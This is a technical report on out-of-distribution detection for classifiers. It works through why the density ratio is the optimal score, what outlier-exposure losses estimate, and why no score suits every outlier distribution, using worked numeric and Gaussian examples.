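# Bayes-optimal out-of-distribution scores and what outlier-exposure training objectives estimate

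## Out-of-distribution detection, outlier exposure and scores

Out-of-distribution detection recognises inputs outside the range of data a machine-learning model is meant for. An ordinary classifier with K classes has no output for an input that belongs to none of them, so it divides its confidence among the K classes anyway, sometimes putting nearly all of it on one. Engineers therefore pair the classifier with a detector, which gives each input a score and flags inputs with low scores. One large family of methods trains the detector, or the classifier itself, on a collection of stand-in outliers.

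*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) uses 14,427 skin-disease cases that medical assistants photographed with consumer cameras at 17 sites in California and Hawaii. Twenty-six common conditions had at least 100 cases each, enough to train on. Another 199 conditions had fewer, in some instances a single case. These conditions are individually rare, but the 26 common ones still account for only about 80% of cases in the tele-dermatology data behind the study. A classifier trained to choose among the 26 common conditions will assign one of them even when the photograph shows a different disease.

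The in-distribution, written p(x|in), is the distribution of inputs the classifier is meant for, and samples from it are called inliers. The out-distribution, p(x|out), is the distribution of inputs to flag, and samples from it are called outliers. Which inputs count as inliers or outliers depends on the classifier's task, so a photograph of psoriasis can be an inlier for one classifier and an outlier for another.

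Some outliers are much easier to spot than others. In the usage of *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark suite for image detectors, near outliers differ from the inliers only in meaning, while far outliers also differ plainly in visual style. For the skin classifier an unseen disease is a near outlier; a picture with no skin in it is a far one. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, tested a classifier of apple-leaf diseases on cars and textures as far outliers and on flowers as near ones. There is also a limiting case, which *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) names "adjacent": the same face, say, wearing an expression that is missing from the training labels. The difference in difficulty can be wide. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) put the best detection rates of its day near 99% for telling CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes)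 from pictures of house numbers, and at about 85% for telling it from CIFAR-10, a sister set with ten other classes. (The percentages are AUROC values, defined below; guessing gives 50%.)

### The mixture and the score

Suppose a deployed system receives inputs from both distributions. If p(in) is the share of inliers and p(out) = 1 − p(in) the share of outliers, the stream as a whole has density

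p(x) = p(in) p(x|in) + p(out) p(x|out).

Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a particular x is an inlier, the inlier posterior:

p(in|x) = p(in) p(x|in) / p(x) = L(x) / (L(x) + λ).

Here L(x) = p(x|in) / p(x|out) is the density ratio, and λ = p(out) / p(in) is the outlier weight. L depends on what inliers and outliers look like, while λ depends only on how common each is. If the inliers are common skin conditions and make up four in five cases, λ is 0.25. The test set of Guha Roy and colleagues had 1,192 inliers and 937 outliers, so λ is about 0.79. A photograph with L = 4 is an inlier with probability 0.94 when λ is 0.25 and 0.84 when λ is 0.79.

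Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) use this setup in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* and point out that the inlier posterior is undefined at any x where both densities are zero. They therefore recommend an out-distribution that covers the entire input space, so that the detector has a defined target for every input.

A score is a function s(x) that should be higher for inliers than for outliers. The detector accepts x if s(x) is at least a threshold t and flags it otherwise. Users typically choose t so that most inliers are accepted, for example 95% (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *AOE*). Sign conventions differ between papers. In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) gives outliers high scores and says that other methods do the opposite. The rest of this report gives inliers high scores.

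Two figures dominate the reporting of results. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random inlier outscores a random outlier, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s(x) > s(z)) + ½ P(s(x) = s(z)),

where x comes from p(x|in) and z, independently, from p(x|out). Take two inliers with scores 0.9 and 0.6 and two outliers with scores 0.6 and 0.2. Of the four pairs the inlier wins three and ties one, so the AUROC is 3.5/4, or 87.5%.

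The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR at 95% TPR) treats inliers as the positive class. One sets the threshold so that 95% of inliers pass, then reports the share of outliers that also pass, so lower is better. This metric describes a single strict threshold, whereas AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, and the two can give very different impressions. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier tested on images of house numbers, Bitterwolf and colleagues measured an AUROC of 93.5% but a false positive rate of 47.9%, meaning that nearly half of the house numbers passed as inliers. Neither metric depends on p(in), because each uses the inlier and outlier distributions separately.

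### When two scores are equivalent

Doubling a score or passing it through a sigmoid changes its values but does not change either figure. Bitterwolf and colleagues call two scores f and g equivalent if they have the same AUROC for every possible pair of an in-distribution and an out-distribution. They prove that f and g are equivalent exactly when f = φ(g) for some strictly increasing function φ.

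One direction is immediate. A strictly increasing φ preserves every "greater than" and every tie, and AUROC depends on nothing else.

For the other direction, suppose f and g have the same AUROC for every pair of distributions. For any two inputs x and z, let the in-distribution put all its mass on x and the out-distribution all its mass on z. The AUROC of f is then 1 if f(x) > f(z), ½ if the two are equal, and 0 otherwise, and likewise for g. Since the AUROCs agree, f and g must order x and z in the same way. Let φ(a) be the value of f at any input where g equals a. This is well defined because inputs tied under g are also tied under f, and φ is strictly increasing because f and g order all inputs the same way.

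The word "strictly" rules out transformations that create ties. For example, rounding a score to one decimal place never reverses the order of two inputs, but it creates ties, so the rounded score is not equivalent to the original.

From here on, two scores are "equivalent" if they rank all inputs the same way. Equivalent scores also have the same false positive rate at 95% TPR, or at any other true positive rate, provided each has its own threshold. If two scores are not equivalent, they perform differently on some pair of distributions, but the proof only guarantees a pair in which each distribution is concentrated on a single point, so two inequivalent scores may still perform almost identically on real photograph datasets.

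### Losses and their population optima

A neural classifier ends in K real numbers per input, the logits f₁(x), …, f_K(x). The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

p̂(k|x) = exp f_k(x) / Σⱼ exp fⱼ(x).

Adding the same constant to all K logits leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The standard baseline score is the largest of these K probabilities, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The usual training loss is cross-entropy, which equals −log p̂(y|x) for an input with label y, or −Σₖ qₖ log p̂(k|x) if the target is a distribution q over the classes.

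The population optimum of a loss, which many papers call its Bayes-optimal solution, is the function that minimises the expected loss given unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. Because the model is unrestricted, we can find the optimum by choosing the best output at each x separately. For example, the expected cross-entropy on labelled inliers at a given x is −Σₖ p(k|x,in) log p̂(k|x), where p(k|x,in) is the class posterior, the probability of label k given x and given that x is an inlier. Setting p̂ equal to the class posterior minimises this loss. Any other choice increases it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is positive whenever they differ. The population optimum of an ordinary classifier is therefore p(y|x,in).

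A real network, with finite data and a fixed architecture, may end up far from the population optimum of its loss, and how far is an empirical question. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe their own derivations as "asymptotic statements". They warn that convergence can be infinitely slow and that each method can have its own biases, which is why they also ran experiments.

Where p(x|in) is zero, the ordinary classifier's loss contains no term, so every output is equally optimal and the MSP of an outlier depends entirely on how the classifier extrapolates. This extrapolation can be poor. Shah's baseline reached 93% balanced accuracy on five classes of apple leaf, but its AUROC against flowers was 41.5%, below the chance level of 50%, which means that a random flower received a more confident prediction than a random apple leaf more than half the time.

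### A short history of surrogate outliers

Early work on detection mostly looked for better scores to compute from an already trained classifier. In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) instead changed the training, adding a penalty on outliers to the usual cross-entropy on inliers. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution over the K classes to the classifier's output. It pushes the classifier towards giving every class probability 1/K on an outlier, and so towards a low MSP.

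The choice of training outliers matters. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the inliers and house numbers as the training outliers, with a threshold that passed 95% of inliers. Training on these outliers raised the share of house numbers the detector caught from 13.7% to 99.8%, but the share it caught of Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs absent from training, fell from 13.6% to 9.9%. When CIFAR-10 and the house numbers swapped roles, the detector caught nearly all outliers, including kinds absent from training. In response, Lee and colleagues trained a generative network to produce artificial outliers close to the edge of the in-distribution, reasoning that a classifier that is unsure just outside that edge will also be unsure further out.

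Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, kept the penalty and changed the data. They used large, varied collections of real material as surrogate outliers, meaning auxiliary data that stand in for the unknown outliers of deployment. For the CIFAR classifiers this was 80 Million Tiny Images, a set of pictures from the web, minus the images it shares with CIFAR. For text classifiers it was sentences from Wikipedia. They named the method outlier exposure (OE). For classifiers its objective is

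E over inliers [−log p̂(y|x)] + λ · E over surrogate outliers [−(1/K) Σₖ log p̂(k|x)].

The second term is the cross-entropy to uniform labels. It differs from the penalty of Lee and colleagues only by the constant log K, so both have the same minimiser. The weight λ, which Hendrycks and colleagues set to 0.5 for images and 1 for text, corresponds to p(out)/p(in) in the mixture. The score at test time is still the MSP.

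Averaged over many kinds of unseen outliers, the AUROC of the CIFAR-10 classifier rose from 89.3% to 97.8%. A house-number classifier learned to flag emojis although its surrogate outliers were natural photographs. Distorting images with noise to make synthetic outliers did not help: the network memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. (The false positive rates in Hendrycks and colleagues run the other way from the definition above. They treat outliers as the positive class, so their drop from 34.9% to 9.5% on CIFAR-10 is a drop in the share of inliers that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of outliers.)

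According to Wan and colleagues, most methods based on outlier exposure still use uniform labels, though some synthesise harder outliers and at least one assigns outliers to an extra class, number K+1. *RankOOD* (2025) compares its own method, which trains without outliers, with several competitors. Only outlier exposure did better on near outliers, while RankOOD came out ahead on far outliers for two of the three inlier datasets. Benchmarks have become stricter about leakage. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) supplies a surrogate set of 597 classes, none of which occurs among the test outliers.

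Valdenegro-Toro is much more skeptical of training on outliers. He argues that a discriminator trained to tell inliers from a chosen outlier dataset will do well on that dataset and fail on others, so the approach suits only settings where the outliers are well known in advance. This matches the house-number experiment of Lee and colleagues exactly but fits the results of Hendrycks and colleagues poorly, probably because their surrogate data was broad. A detector trained on a narrow benchmark set learns about that set, while millions of varied web images overlap with many of the outliers that might appear later.

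There are at least four ways to use the same surrogate outliers in training. One can give them uniform labels, train a binary discriminator between them and the inliers, put them in an extra background class, or push their energy (a quantity computed from the logits) above a margin. The choice can affect results. Guha Roy and colleagues trained on 68 rare conditions as surrogate outliers and tested on 65 others. With the same pretrained network throughout, AUROC was 72.1% for the MSP with no outliers in training, 72.9% for outlier exposure with uniform labels, and 75.6% for a background class.

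If uniform labels and a background class give different results, the two losses may be estimating different things, and their scores would then rank inputs differently even with unlimited data. Or the scores may be equivalent at the optimum, and the network, with only 1,111 training outliers, may have got closer to it with one loss than with the other. An AUROC table can't distinguish these explanations. To do that, one has to work out the population optimum of each loss and check whether the resulting scores are equivalent.

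## The density ratio is the best score when the outlier distribution is known

Ideally, a detector would compute the density ratio L(x) = p(x|in) / p(x|out). If we know both densities exactly, no score separates inliers from outliers better. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, trace the idea to Bishop, who in 1994 treated detection as a choice between two models of where an input came from. They give two arguments for the ratio, one from the theory of hypothesis tests and one from Bayes' rule.

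### Four inputs

Suppose a classifier has four classes (K = 4) and receives only four distinct inputs, A to D. The number of inputs is unrelated to the number of classes.

| Input | Share of inliers | Share of outliers | L | Inlier posterior, λ = 1 | Inlier posterior, λ = 0.25 | Largest class posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
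| C | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.083 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

A is a typical, clear-cut inlier. B is also common among inliers, but its class is ambiguous, and the best label is right only 40% of the time. C is twice as common among outliers as among inliers, but if it is an inlier, its class is almost certain. D is usually an outlier, and its class is also ambiguous.

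The ratio ranks the inputs A, B, C, D. To get its AUROC, take each input as the inlier in turn and add up the outliers it beats, plus half of those it ties with:

0.50 × (0.95 + 0.025) + 0.30 × (0.90 + 0.025) + 0.15 × (0.60 + 0.15) + 0.05 × (0 + 0.30)
= 0.4875 + 0.2775 + 0.1125 + 0.015 = 0.8925.

Compare the largest class posterior, which is the MSP of an ordinary classifier at its population optimum. It ties A with C at 0.95 and B with D at 0.40. The upper pair holds 0.65 of the inliers and 0.35 of the outliers, so the AUROC is

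0.65 × (0.65 + 0.175) + 0.35 × (0 + 0.325) = 0.65.

This classifier has learned its class probabilities perfectly, and it is still a poor detector.

### The Neyman–Pearson argument

A detector's false-alarm rate is the share of inliers it flags, and its detection rate is the share of outliers it flags (statisticians call this the power of a test). Neither rate means much alone, because flagging nothing gives a false-alarm rate of zero and flagging everything gives a detection rate of 100%. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, asked which rule has the highest detection rate for a given false-alarm rate. They wanted rules by which, over many cases, "we shall not be too often wrong", having given up on tests that settle whether a particular hypothesis is true.

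Their answer, in the notation used here, is to flag the set R of all inputs with L(x) ≤ k, for some constant k > 0. The claim is that any other set R′ with a false-alarm rate no higher than R's catches no more outliers than R does.

Where the two sets overlap they catch the same outliers, so only the inputs that belong to one set and not the other matter. Write P_in and P_out for the share of inliers and of outliers that fall in a set. Every x in R satisfies p(x|in) ≤ k p(x|out), and every x outside R satisfies the reverse. Therefore

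k P_out(R only) ≥ P_in(R only) ≥ P_in(R′ only) ≥ k P_out(R′ only).

The middle step holds because R′ has no more false alarms than R. Dividing by k and adding back the overlap proves the claim.

In the four-input example, k = 1 gives R = {C, D}, with a false-alarm rate of 0.20 and a detection rate of 0.90. Suppose an engineer would rather flag B than C, perhaps because the classifier is so unsure about B. Dropping C lowers the false-alarm rate by 0.15, and flagging half of the Bs raises it by the same amount. The detection rate loses 0.30 from C and gains 0.025 from B, so it falls to 0.625.

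With only four inputs, a plain threshold on L can produce only the false-alarm rates 0, 0.05, 0.20, 0.50 and 1. To reach a rate in between, the detector flags a random fraction of the inputs that sit exactly at the threshold. For example, flagging every D and a third of the Cs gives a false-alarm rate of 0.10 and a detection rate of 0.70. *Feature Cross Search via Submodular Optimization* (Chen, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2021) includes this randomization in its definition of the curve below. The inequalities above also hold for such rules, with fractions of inputs in place of whole ones.

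The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve of a score plots its detection rate against its false-alarm rate over all thresholds. By the lemma, the curve of L is at least as high as that of any other score at every false-alarm rate, so the area under it is the largest possible. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* proves this, and also proves that the area equals the pairwise probability that defines the AUROC. In the example, the area consists of four strips with widths 0.05, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.50 and average heights 0.30, 0.75, 0.925 and 0.975. Their areas are the same four products as before, in reverse order.

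The false positive rate at 95% TPR comes from a single point on the same curve. In the terms of *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026), it is one minus the power of the test at level 0.05, so L minimises it too. Flagging only D rejects exactly 5% of the inliers and catches 60% of the outliers, missing the other 40%. A detector based on the largest class posterior has to flag B and D first, and it can't tell them apart. Within the same 5% limit, it can flag only one in seven of the points in B and D, so it catches about 9% of the outliers and misses 91%.

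### The Bayes argument

The second argument starts from costs. Let a be the cost of flagging an inlier and b the cost of accepting an outlier. Flagging x costs a · p(in|x) on average, and accepting it costs b · (1 − p(in|x)). Flagging is cheaper when

p(in|x) < b / (a + b), or equivalently L(x) < λ b/a.

The inlier posterior p(in|x) = L/(L + λ) strictly increases with the ratio L, because its derivative λ/(L + λ)² is positive for every λ > 0. The two conditions are therefore the same, and the posterior and the ratio are equivalent scores, as Bitterwolf and colleagues state in a lemma.

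So the frequency of outliers and how bad each error is affect only the threshold on L, not the order A, B, C, D. When the two errors are equally bad and λ = 1, the threshold is 1 and the detector flags C and D. If outliers become rarer and λ drops to 0.25, the threshold also drops to 0.25 and the detector flags only D, since two thirds of the Cs are now inliers. If instead λ stays at 1 and a missed outlier is eight times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold rises to 8 and the detector flags B as well, although 86% of the Bs are inliers.

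An engineer who doesn't know how common outliers will be can therefore still choose the right score and set the threshold later. Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, rely on this to detect unknown objects in road scenes. They derive their detector as if inliers and outliers were equally common, and note that any other proportion only multiplies the ratio by a constant, which only changes the threshold needed. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, state more generally that the solution is a threshold on the ratio, whether one caps the rate of one error or weighs the two errors against each other, and that only the value of the threshold differs. Neyman and Pearson left that value to the investigator, comparing the choice to deciding how many judges'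 votes should convict a prisoner.

### Changing coordinates

An image file can store brightness on a linear scale or on a curved one. The picture is the same, but the numbers differ, and so do the densities. If g is an invertible, smooth change of coordinates with Jacobian matrix J(x), the density of the transformed inliers at g(x) is

p′(g(x)|in) = p(x|in) / |det J(x)|.

The determinant records how much g stretches the space around x. Stretching thins out inliers and outliers by the same factor, so the determinant cancels in the ratio:

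p′(g(x)|in) / p′(g(x)|out) = p(x|in) / p(x|out) = L(x).

For example, let x be a brightness between 0 and 1, with p(x|in) = 2x and p(x|out) = 1, so that L = 2x. If we record z = x² instead, the inlier density becomes 1 everywhere and the outlier density becomes 1/(2√z). Their ratio is 2√z, which is still 2x. The inlier density alone favours bright inputs when computed for x, but gives every input the same score when computed for z. A detector that thresholds this density can therefore change its decisions depending on which variable is recorded.

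Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021), in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*, prove that applying the same invertible map to both distributions preserves their density ratio at corresponding points, because the Jacobian factors cancel. Estimating a ratio from samples is hard when the two distributions lie far apart, so they first pass both sets of samples through an invertible neural network that brings them closer together, then estimate the ratio there.

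The guarantee fails for maps that are not invertible, because they merge inputs. The largest class posterior is such a map. It merges A with C and B with D, and the merged groups have ratios 0.65/0.35 ≈ 1.86 and 0.35/0.65 ≈ 0.54. Ranking the groups by these ratios gives the same order as ranking them by the class posterior, so 0.65 is the best AUROC available from that posterior alone, however it is rescaled or thresholded. The same caution applies to detectors that work on a network's internal features, such as the one by Hölle and colleagues. The density ratio of the features is the best score computable from those features, but if the network has discarded information that distinguishes outliers, a better score may be computable from the raw image.

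### The error that remains

Even the best score leaves some errors when inliers and outliers overlap. Neyman and Pearson remark that the two kinds of error "can rarely be eliminated completely". The remaining error depends only on the two distributions, and we can calculate it.

With equal costs, the best rule errs at each x with whichever probability is smaller, that of an inlier or that of an outlier. The total error is therefore

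Σₓ min( p(in) p(x|in), p(out) p(x|out) ),

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous inputs. At λ = 1 the example gives ½ × (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.15. This agrees with the rule found earlier: flagging C and D wrongly flags 20% of the inliers and misses 10% of the outliers, and the average is 15%.

The AUROC has a ceiling of its own, and deriving it gives a direct proof that L attains it. Take two different inputs x and z. Ranking x above z contributes p(x|in) p(z|out) to the AUROC, while ranking z above x contributes p(z|in) p(x|out). The first is larger exactly when L(x) > L(z). Ranking by L therefore collects the larger contribution from every pair at once. Adding up the pairs gives

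best AUROC = ½ + ¼ Σₓ Σ_z | p(x|in) p(z|out) − p(z|in) p(x|out) |.

Chen and colleagues derive this ceiling in terms of the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. For the four inputs, the pairs AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD have differences of 0.010, 0.1425, 0.2975, 0.0825, 0.1775 and 0.075, which sum to 0.785. The double sum counts each pair twice and is multiplied by ¼, so the ceiling is ½ + ½ × 0.785 = 0.8925, as before. (Their expanded sum has ½ where the ¼ should be, which would give 1.285, an impossible value for a probability.) If the two distributions are identical, every difference is zero and the ceiling is ½. It reaches 1 only when the distributions have no inputs in common.

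A low AUROC can therefore result from a bad score or from outliers that really look like inliers. On a photograph dataset, nobody knows the highest achievable AUROC, so we can't tell from the AUROC alone which it is.

### Three Gaussian cases

People often picture outliers as points far from the bulk of the data. Whether the optimal detector flags such points depends on p(x|out), and a single real-valued input is enough to see it. Let the inliers follow N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If the outliers follow N(μ, σ²), then

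log L(x) = log σ − x²/2 + (x − μ)²/(2σ²).

If the outlier distribution is wider, say N(0, 2²), then log L = log 2 − 3x²/8. This falls as x moves away from zero in either direction, so the detector flags both tails.

When the outliers are shifted to N(2, 1), log L = 2 − 2x, which decreases as x increases, so the detector flags only the right tail. It accepts an input at −3 because that value, though extremely unusual for an inlier, is far more unusual for one of these outliers.

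A narrow outlier distribution, N(0, 0.1²), gives log L = log 0.1 + 49.5x². This is lowest at x = 0, so the detector flags the centre, where inliers are densest. Zhang and Wischik use this case to explain that some outliers get a higher inlier density than typical inliers do because outliers can lie inside the in-distribution.

The next table gives the detection rate of each region against each kind of outlier, with every region set to flag 5% of inliers.

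| Flagged region | N(0, 2²) | N(2, 1) | N(0, 0.1²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tails, beyond ±1.96 | 32.7% | 51.6% | 0.0% |
| Right tail, above 1.64 | 20.5% | 63.9% | 0.0% |
| Centre, within ±0.063 | 2.5% | 0.7% | 46.9% |

In each column, the region given by L has the best entry. Using the wrong tail region here catches about twelve percentage points fewer outliers, whereas using a tail region against narrow outliers catches almost none of them.

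Neyman and Pearson worked out all three cases in their 1933 paper, for samples of several observations. They also treated the case where the mean and width both change. When the outliers follow N(2, 2²), the detector flags both tails, but the most inlier-like value is −0.67 rather than the inlier mean of 0, because moving slightly left of 0 reduces the outlier density by a larger proportion than the inlier density.

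Neyman and Pearson also measured how much more often a plausible but suboptimal statistic misses the alternative. In their example, the test uses five observations to distinguish a normal population with known mean from one with the same mean and twice the standard deviation, at a 1% false-alarm rate. The optimal test uses the average squared distance from the known mean and misses the alternative 42% of the time. A test based on the ordinary sample variance, which measures distances from the sample's own mean, misses it 49% of the time. If the alternative has three times the standard deviation, the miss rates are 11% and 17%.

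One need not always know the outlier distribution completely. For every shift to the right, by however much, L falls from left to right, so the same ranking is optimal for all of them. Neyman and Pearson call this a common family of best regions. It also means that a detector can rank perfectly while estimating the ratio badly. Choi and colleagues consider N(m,1) against N(−m,1), where the true ratio is exp(2mx). When m is large, a finite sample probably contains no points from the region between the two groups, and a logistic regression trained to separate them pushes its slope towards infinity instead of 2m. The estimated ratios are then wildly wrong, but any positive slope puts the inputs in the right order. (This luck is special to one dimension. With more, the direction of the slope matters too.)

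### The conditions behind the proofs

Both arguments assume that p(x|out) is fixed, though it may be a mixture of many kinds of outlier. An adversary who knows the detector breaks this assumption. In the four-input example, the adversary would send only As, which the detector passes unless it flags everything. The in-distribution must also stay fixed. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* describes a case where it doesn't. In systems that draw boxes around objects in a scene, the distribution to test against changes with the box.

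The detector also scores each input on its own, which is optimal only if the inputs arrive independently. A faulty camera produces a run of outliers, and a detector can do better by scoring the run as a whole if it is given that the inputs share a source. *Diffusion-Based Hypothesis Testing and Change-Point Detection* (2025) recounts that the optimal test for n independent draws from the same distribution adds up their log ratios. A single C has L = 0.5 and, at λ = 1, a one-in-three chance of being an inlier. Five Cs known to share a source have a joint ratio of 1/32, so if inlier and outlier sources are equally common, the chance that the five came from an inlier source is about 3%.

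For L to be the best score, detection must also be the only goal. L depends on the densities of the inputs, not on their labels, so it ranks B well above C even though the classifier mislabels 60% of inlier Bs and only 5% of inlier Cs. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the optimal score changes when the task combines detection with classification.

The first condition, that someone knows p(x|out), is the hardest to meet. Hölle and colleagues observe that, for road scenes, this distribution would have to represent every kind of object missing from the training classes. As a substitute, they cut objects out of another dataset and paste them into their training images.

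## No score is best for every kind of outlier

The density ratio is optimal only for the outlier distribution in its denominator. Unless that distribution is specified, no ranking is best. For example, a score that ranks x above x′ has an AUROC of 1 if every inlier is x and every outlier is x′, but an AUROC of 0 if every inlier is x′ and every outlier is x.

### The argument when the inliers are known

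Fixing the in-distribution changes less than one might hope, even though it answers the objection that the swap is unfair because only the outliers are unknown.

1. Fix p(x|in) and a score. For each possible outlier z, let W(z) be the share of inliers that outscore z, with ties counting half.
2. The AUROC against any out-distribution is the average of W over its outliers, Σ_z p(z|out) W(z).
3. If outliers were distributed exactly like inliers, the AUROC would be ½, since two draws from the same distribution are equally likely to win. So W averages ½ over the inliers.
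4. Therefore either the score ties all the inputs that inliers can produce, or W is below ½ for at least one of them.
5. In the second case, outliers concentrated on that input push the AUROC below chance.

So any score that distinguishes between inliers at all is worse than guessing for some outliers. In the four-input example, the original ranking A, B, C, D has W = 0.25 at A, 0.65 at B, 0.875 at C and 0.975 at D. It does badly when the outliers are mostly As:

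| Input | Share of inliers | Original outliers | New outliers | L for the new outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 1 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1 |

Against the new outliers, the original ranking has an AUROC of 0.60 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.65 + 0.15 × 0.875 + 0.05 × 0.975 = 0.46. The optimal ranking for the new outliers puts B first, ties C with D, and puts A last. Its AUROC against them is only 0.56 because they look so much like inliers. Against the original outliers, its AUROC is 0.41, compared with 0.89 for the original ranking. Each ranking is therefore worse than chance on the outliers for which the other is optimal.

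Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove a related result using ties. A score maps each image to one number, so many images share a value. Moving probability among images with the same value changes the distribution of images but not the distribution of scores. The largest class posterior, for instance, ties A with C and B with D. Let the outliers be 65% C and 35% D. None of them are A or B, which make up 80% of the inliers, but each tied pair holds the same share of outliers as of inliers. The AUROC of the class posterior is therefore exactly ½, while the density ratio would reach 0.91. *GradPCA* (2025) contains a similar theorem for detectors that only accept or reject.

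Averaging over many kinds of outlier still requires an outlier model. By step 2, a score's weighted average AUROC over several out-distributions is its AUROC against the mixture with the same weights, so choosing the weights means choosing an outlier model.

One can also work backwards from a score to the outliers it suits. Zhang and Wischik do this for detectors that flag inputs with high entropy H in their predicted class probabilities. Such a detector ranks by the density ratio if p(x|out) is proportional to exp(H) · p(x|in). Doing the same for the largest class posterior in the four-input example gives outliers that are 34% A, 48% B, 10% C and 8% D. These are much like the inliers, except that ambiguous inputs are more common, and few people who use the MSP would describe the outliers they worry about that way. Other out-distributions would also work, since rescaling the score gives a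 different one.

### Disjoint supports

Step 4 does not cover a score that gives all inliers the same value and ranks every other input below them. Such a score never does worse than chance, and it is perfect if the two distributions have disjoint supports, meaning that no input can come from both.

Zhang and colleagues think it is realistic to assume that inliers and outliers have disjoint supports in standard benchmarks. For example, nobody expects to draw a house number from CIFAR-10. With disjoint supports, the true inlier density is zero at every outlier, so it separates inliers from outliers perfectly, and a model that assigns house numbers a high density must be a bad estimate of it. *GradPCA* goes further and defines an outlier as a point outside the support of the in-distribution.

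The detector must still find the support from a finite training set. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that no algorithm trained only on inliers can learn to detect arbitrary outliers, and that disjoint supports do not always help when models have limited capacity. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show that disjoint supports are not enough even with an unrestricted model and no fixed limit on the number of samples. Detection becomes learnable if the supports are more than a known distance τ apart, because the detector can then safely accept everything within τ of a training example.

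Perfect detection is possible in principle when the inlier and outlier distributions have disjoint supports, and a known gap between the supports makes it learnable. But the gap has to be justified. Even disjointness is doubtful for near outliers, because two skin diseases, for example, can look the same in a phone photograph.

### A restricted family of outliers

A less drastic option is to list the out-distributions that might occur. Sometimes one score is optimal for the whole list, as with the Gaussian outliers shifted to the right. Otherwise, the engineer can weight the candidates and use the likelihood ratio between the in-distribution and their mixture.

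A single score can do nearly as well on several kinds of outlier as the best score for each. If the original and new outliers in the table above get equal weight, the optimal ranking becomes B, A, C, D. Its AUROC is 0.88 on the original outliers and 0.54 on the new ones, each within 0.02 of the best possible. In other cases the loss is larger. If Gaussian outliers may be shifted two units in either direction, the detector has to cover both tails, and at a 5% false-alarm rate its detection rate is about twelve percentage points lower than if the direction were known.

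This protection covers only outliers in the family. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much worse a detector does on outliers from a dataset it wasn't fitted to. They fitted a linear detector to the internal features of image classifiers, once with samples from the outlier dataset used for testing and once with samples from other outlier datasets only. With ImageNet as the inliers, the average AUROC was 98.91% when the detector was fitted to the test outlier dataset and 91.65% when it was fitted to the others. With CIFAR-100 as the inliers, it fell from 94.51% to 74.70%, which is lower than the 80.84% achieved by a score that used no outliers.

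Tuning on one outlier dataset was much less risky for detectors with few adjustable parameters. When Lee and Kang used a designated outlier dataset to choose a single constant, performance on other datasets didn't drop.

### Unseen classes

Many researchers would say that they have an outlier model, in which outliers are images of classes missing from the training labels. This "semantic" definition is useful for deciding what should count as an error. Under it, a pencil sketch of a cat is an inlier for a cat–dog classifier, however strange it looks, and a sharp photograph of a fox is an outlier.

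But the definition doesn't give a ranking, because unseen classes might look like A or like D, and it doesn't specify which will appear or how often. Zhang and Wischik also doubt that anyone can define semantics rigorously. They would first choose a stand-in out-distribution and then call "semantic" whatever features the inliers have and the stand-in lacks, so defining "semantic" would still require an outlier model.

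Semantically novel outliers can also be hard to detect. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its outliers from the validation set of ImageNet-1k, the usual 1,000-class benchmark. With thresholds that accepted 95% of inliers, the best detector built on a supervised classifier accepted 64.4% of these outliers. For the weakest classifier, the best of 21 detectors accepted 80.2%.

### A worst-case adversary

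One could design a detector for the worst case instead of modeling the outliers. *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (El-Yaniv and Nisenson, 2010) studies detection as a zero-sum game, motivated by the problem of detecting intruders on a computer system. The detector knows the in-distribution P and chooses r(x), the probability of flagging x, subject to a false-alarm rate of at most δ. An adversary who knows both P and r then picks the out-distribution Q that gives the lowest detection rate.

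If Q can be any distribution, the adversary sends whichever input the detector flags least often. Since r averages at most δ over the inliers, its smallest value on them is also at most δ. The detector therefore can't guarantee a detection rate above δ, and it achieves δ by flagging every input with probability δ. If it can't randomise, it can't guarantee any detection rate above zero.

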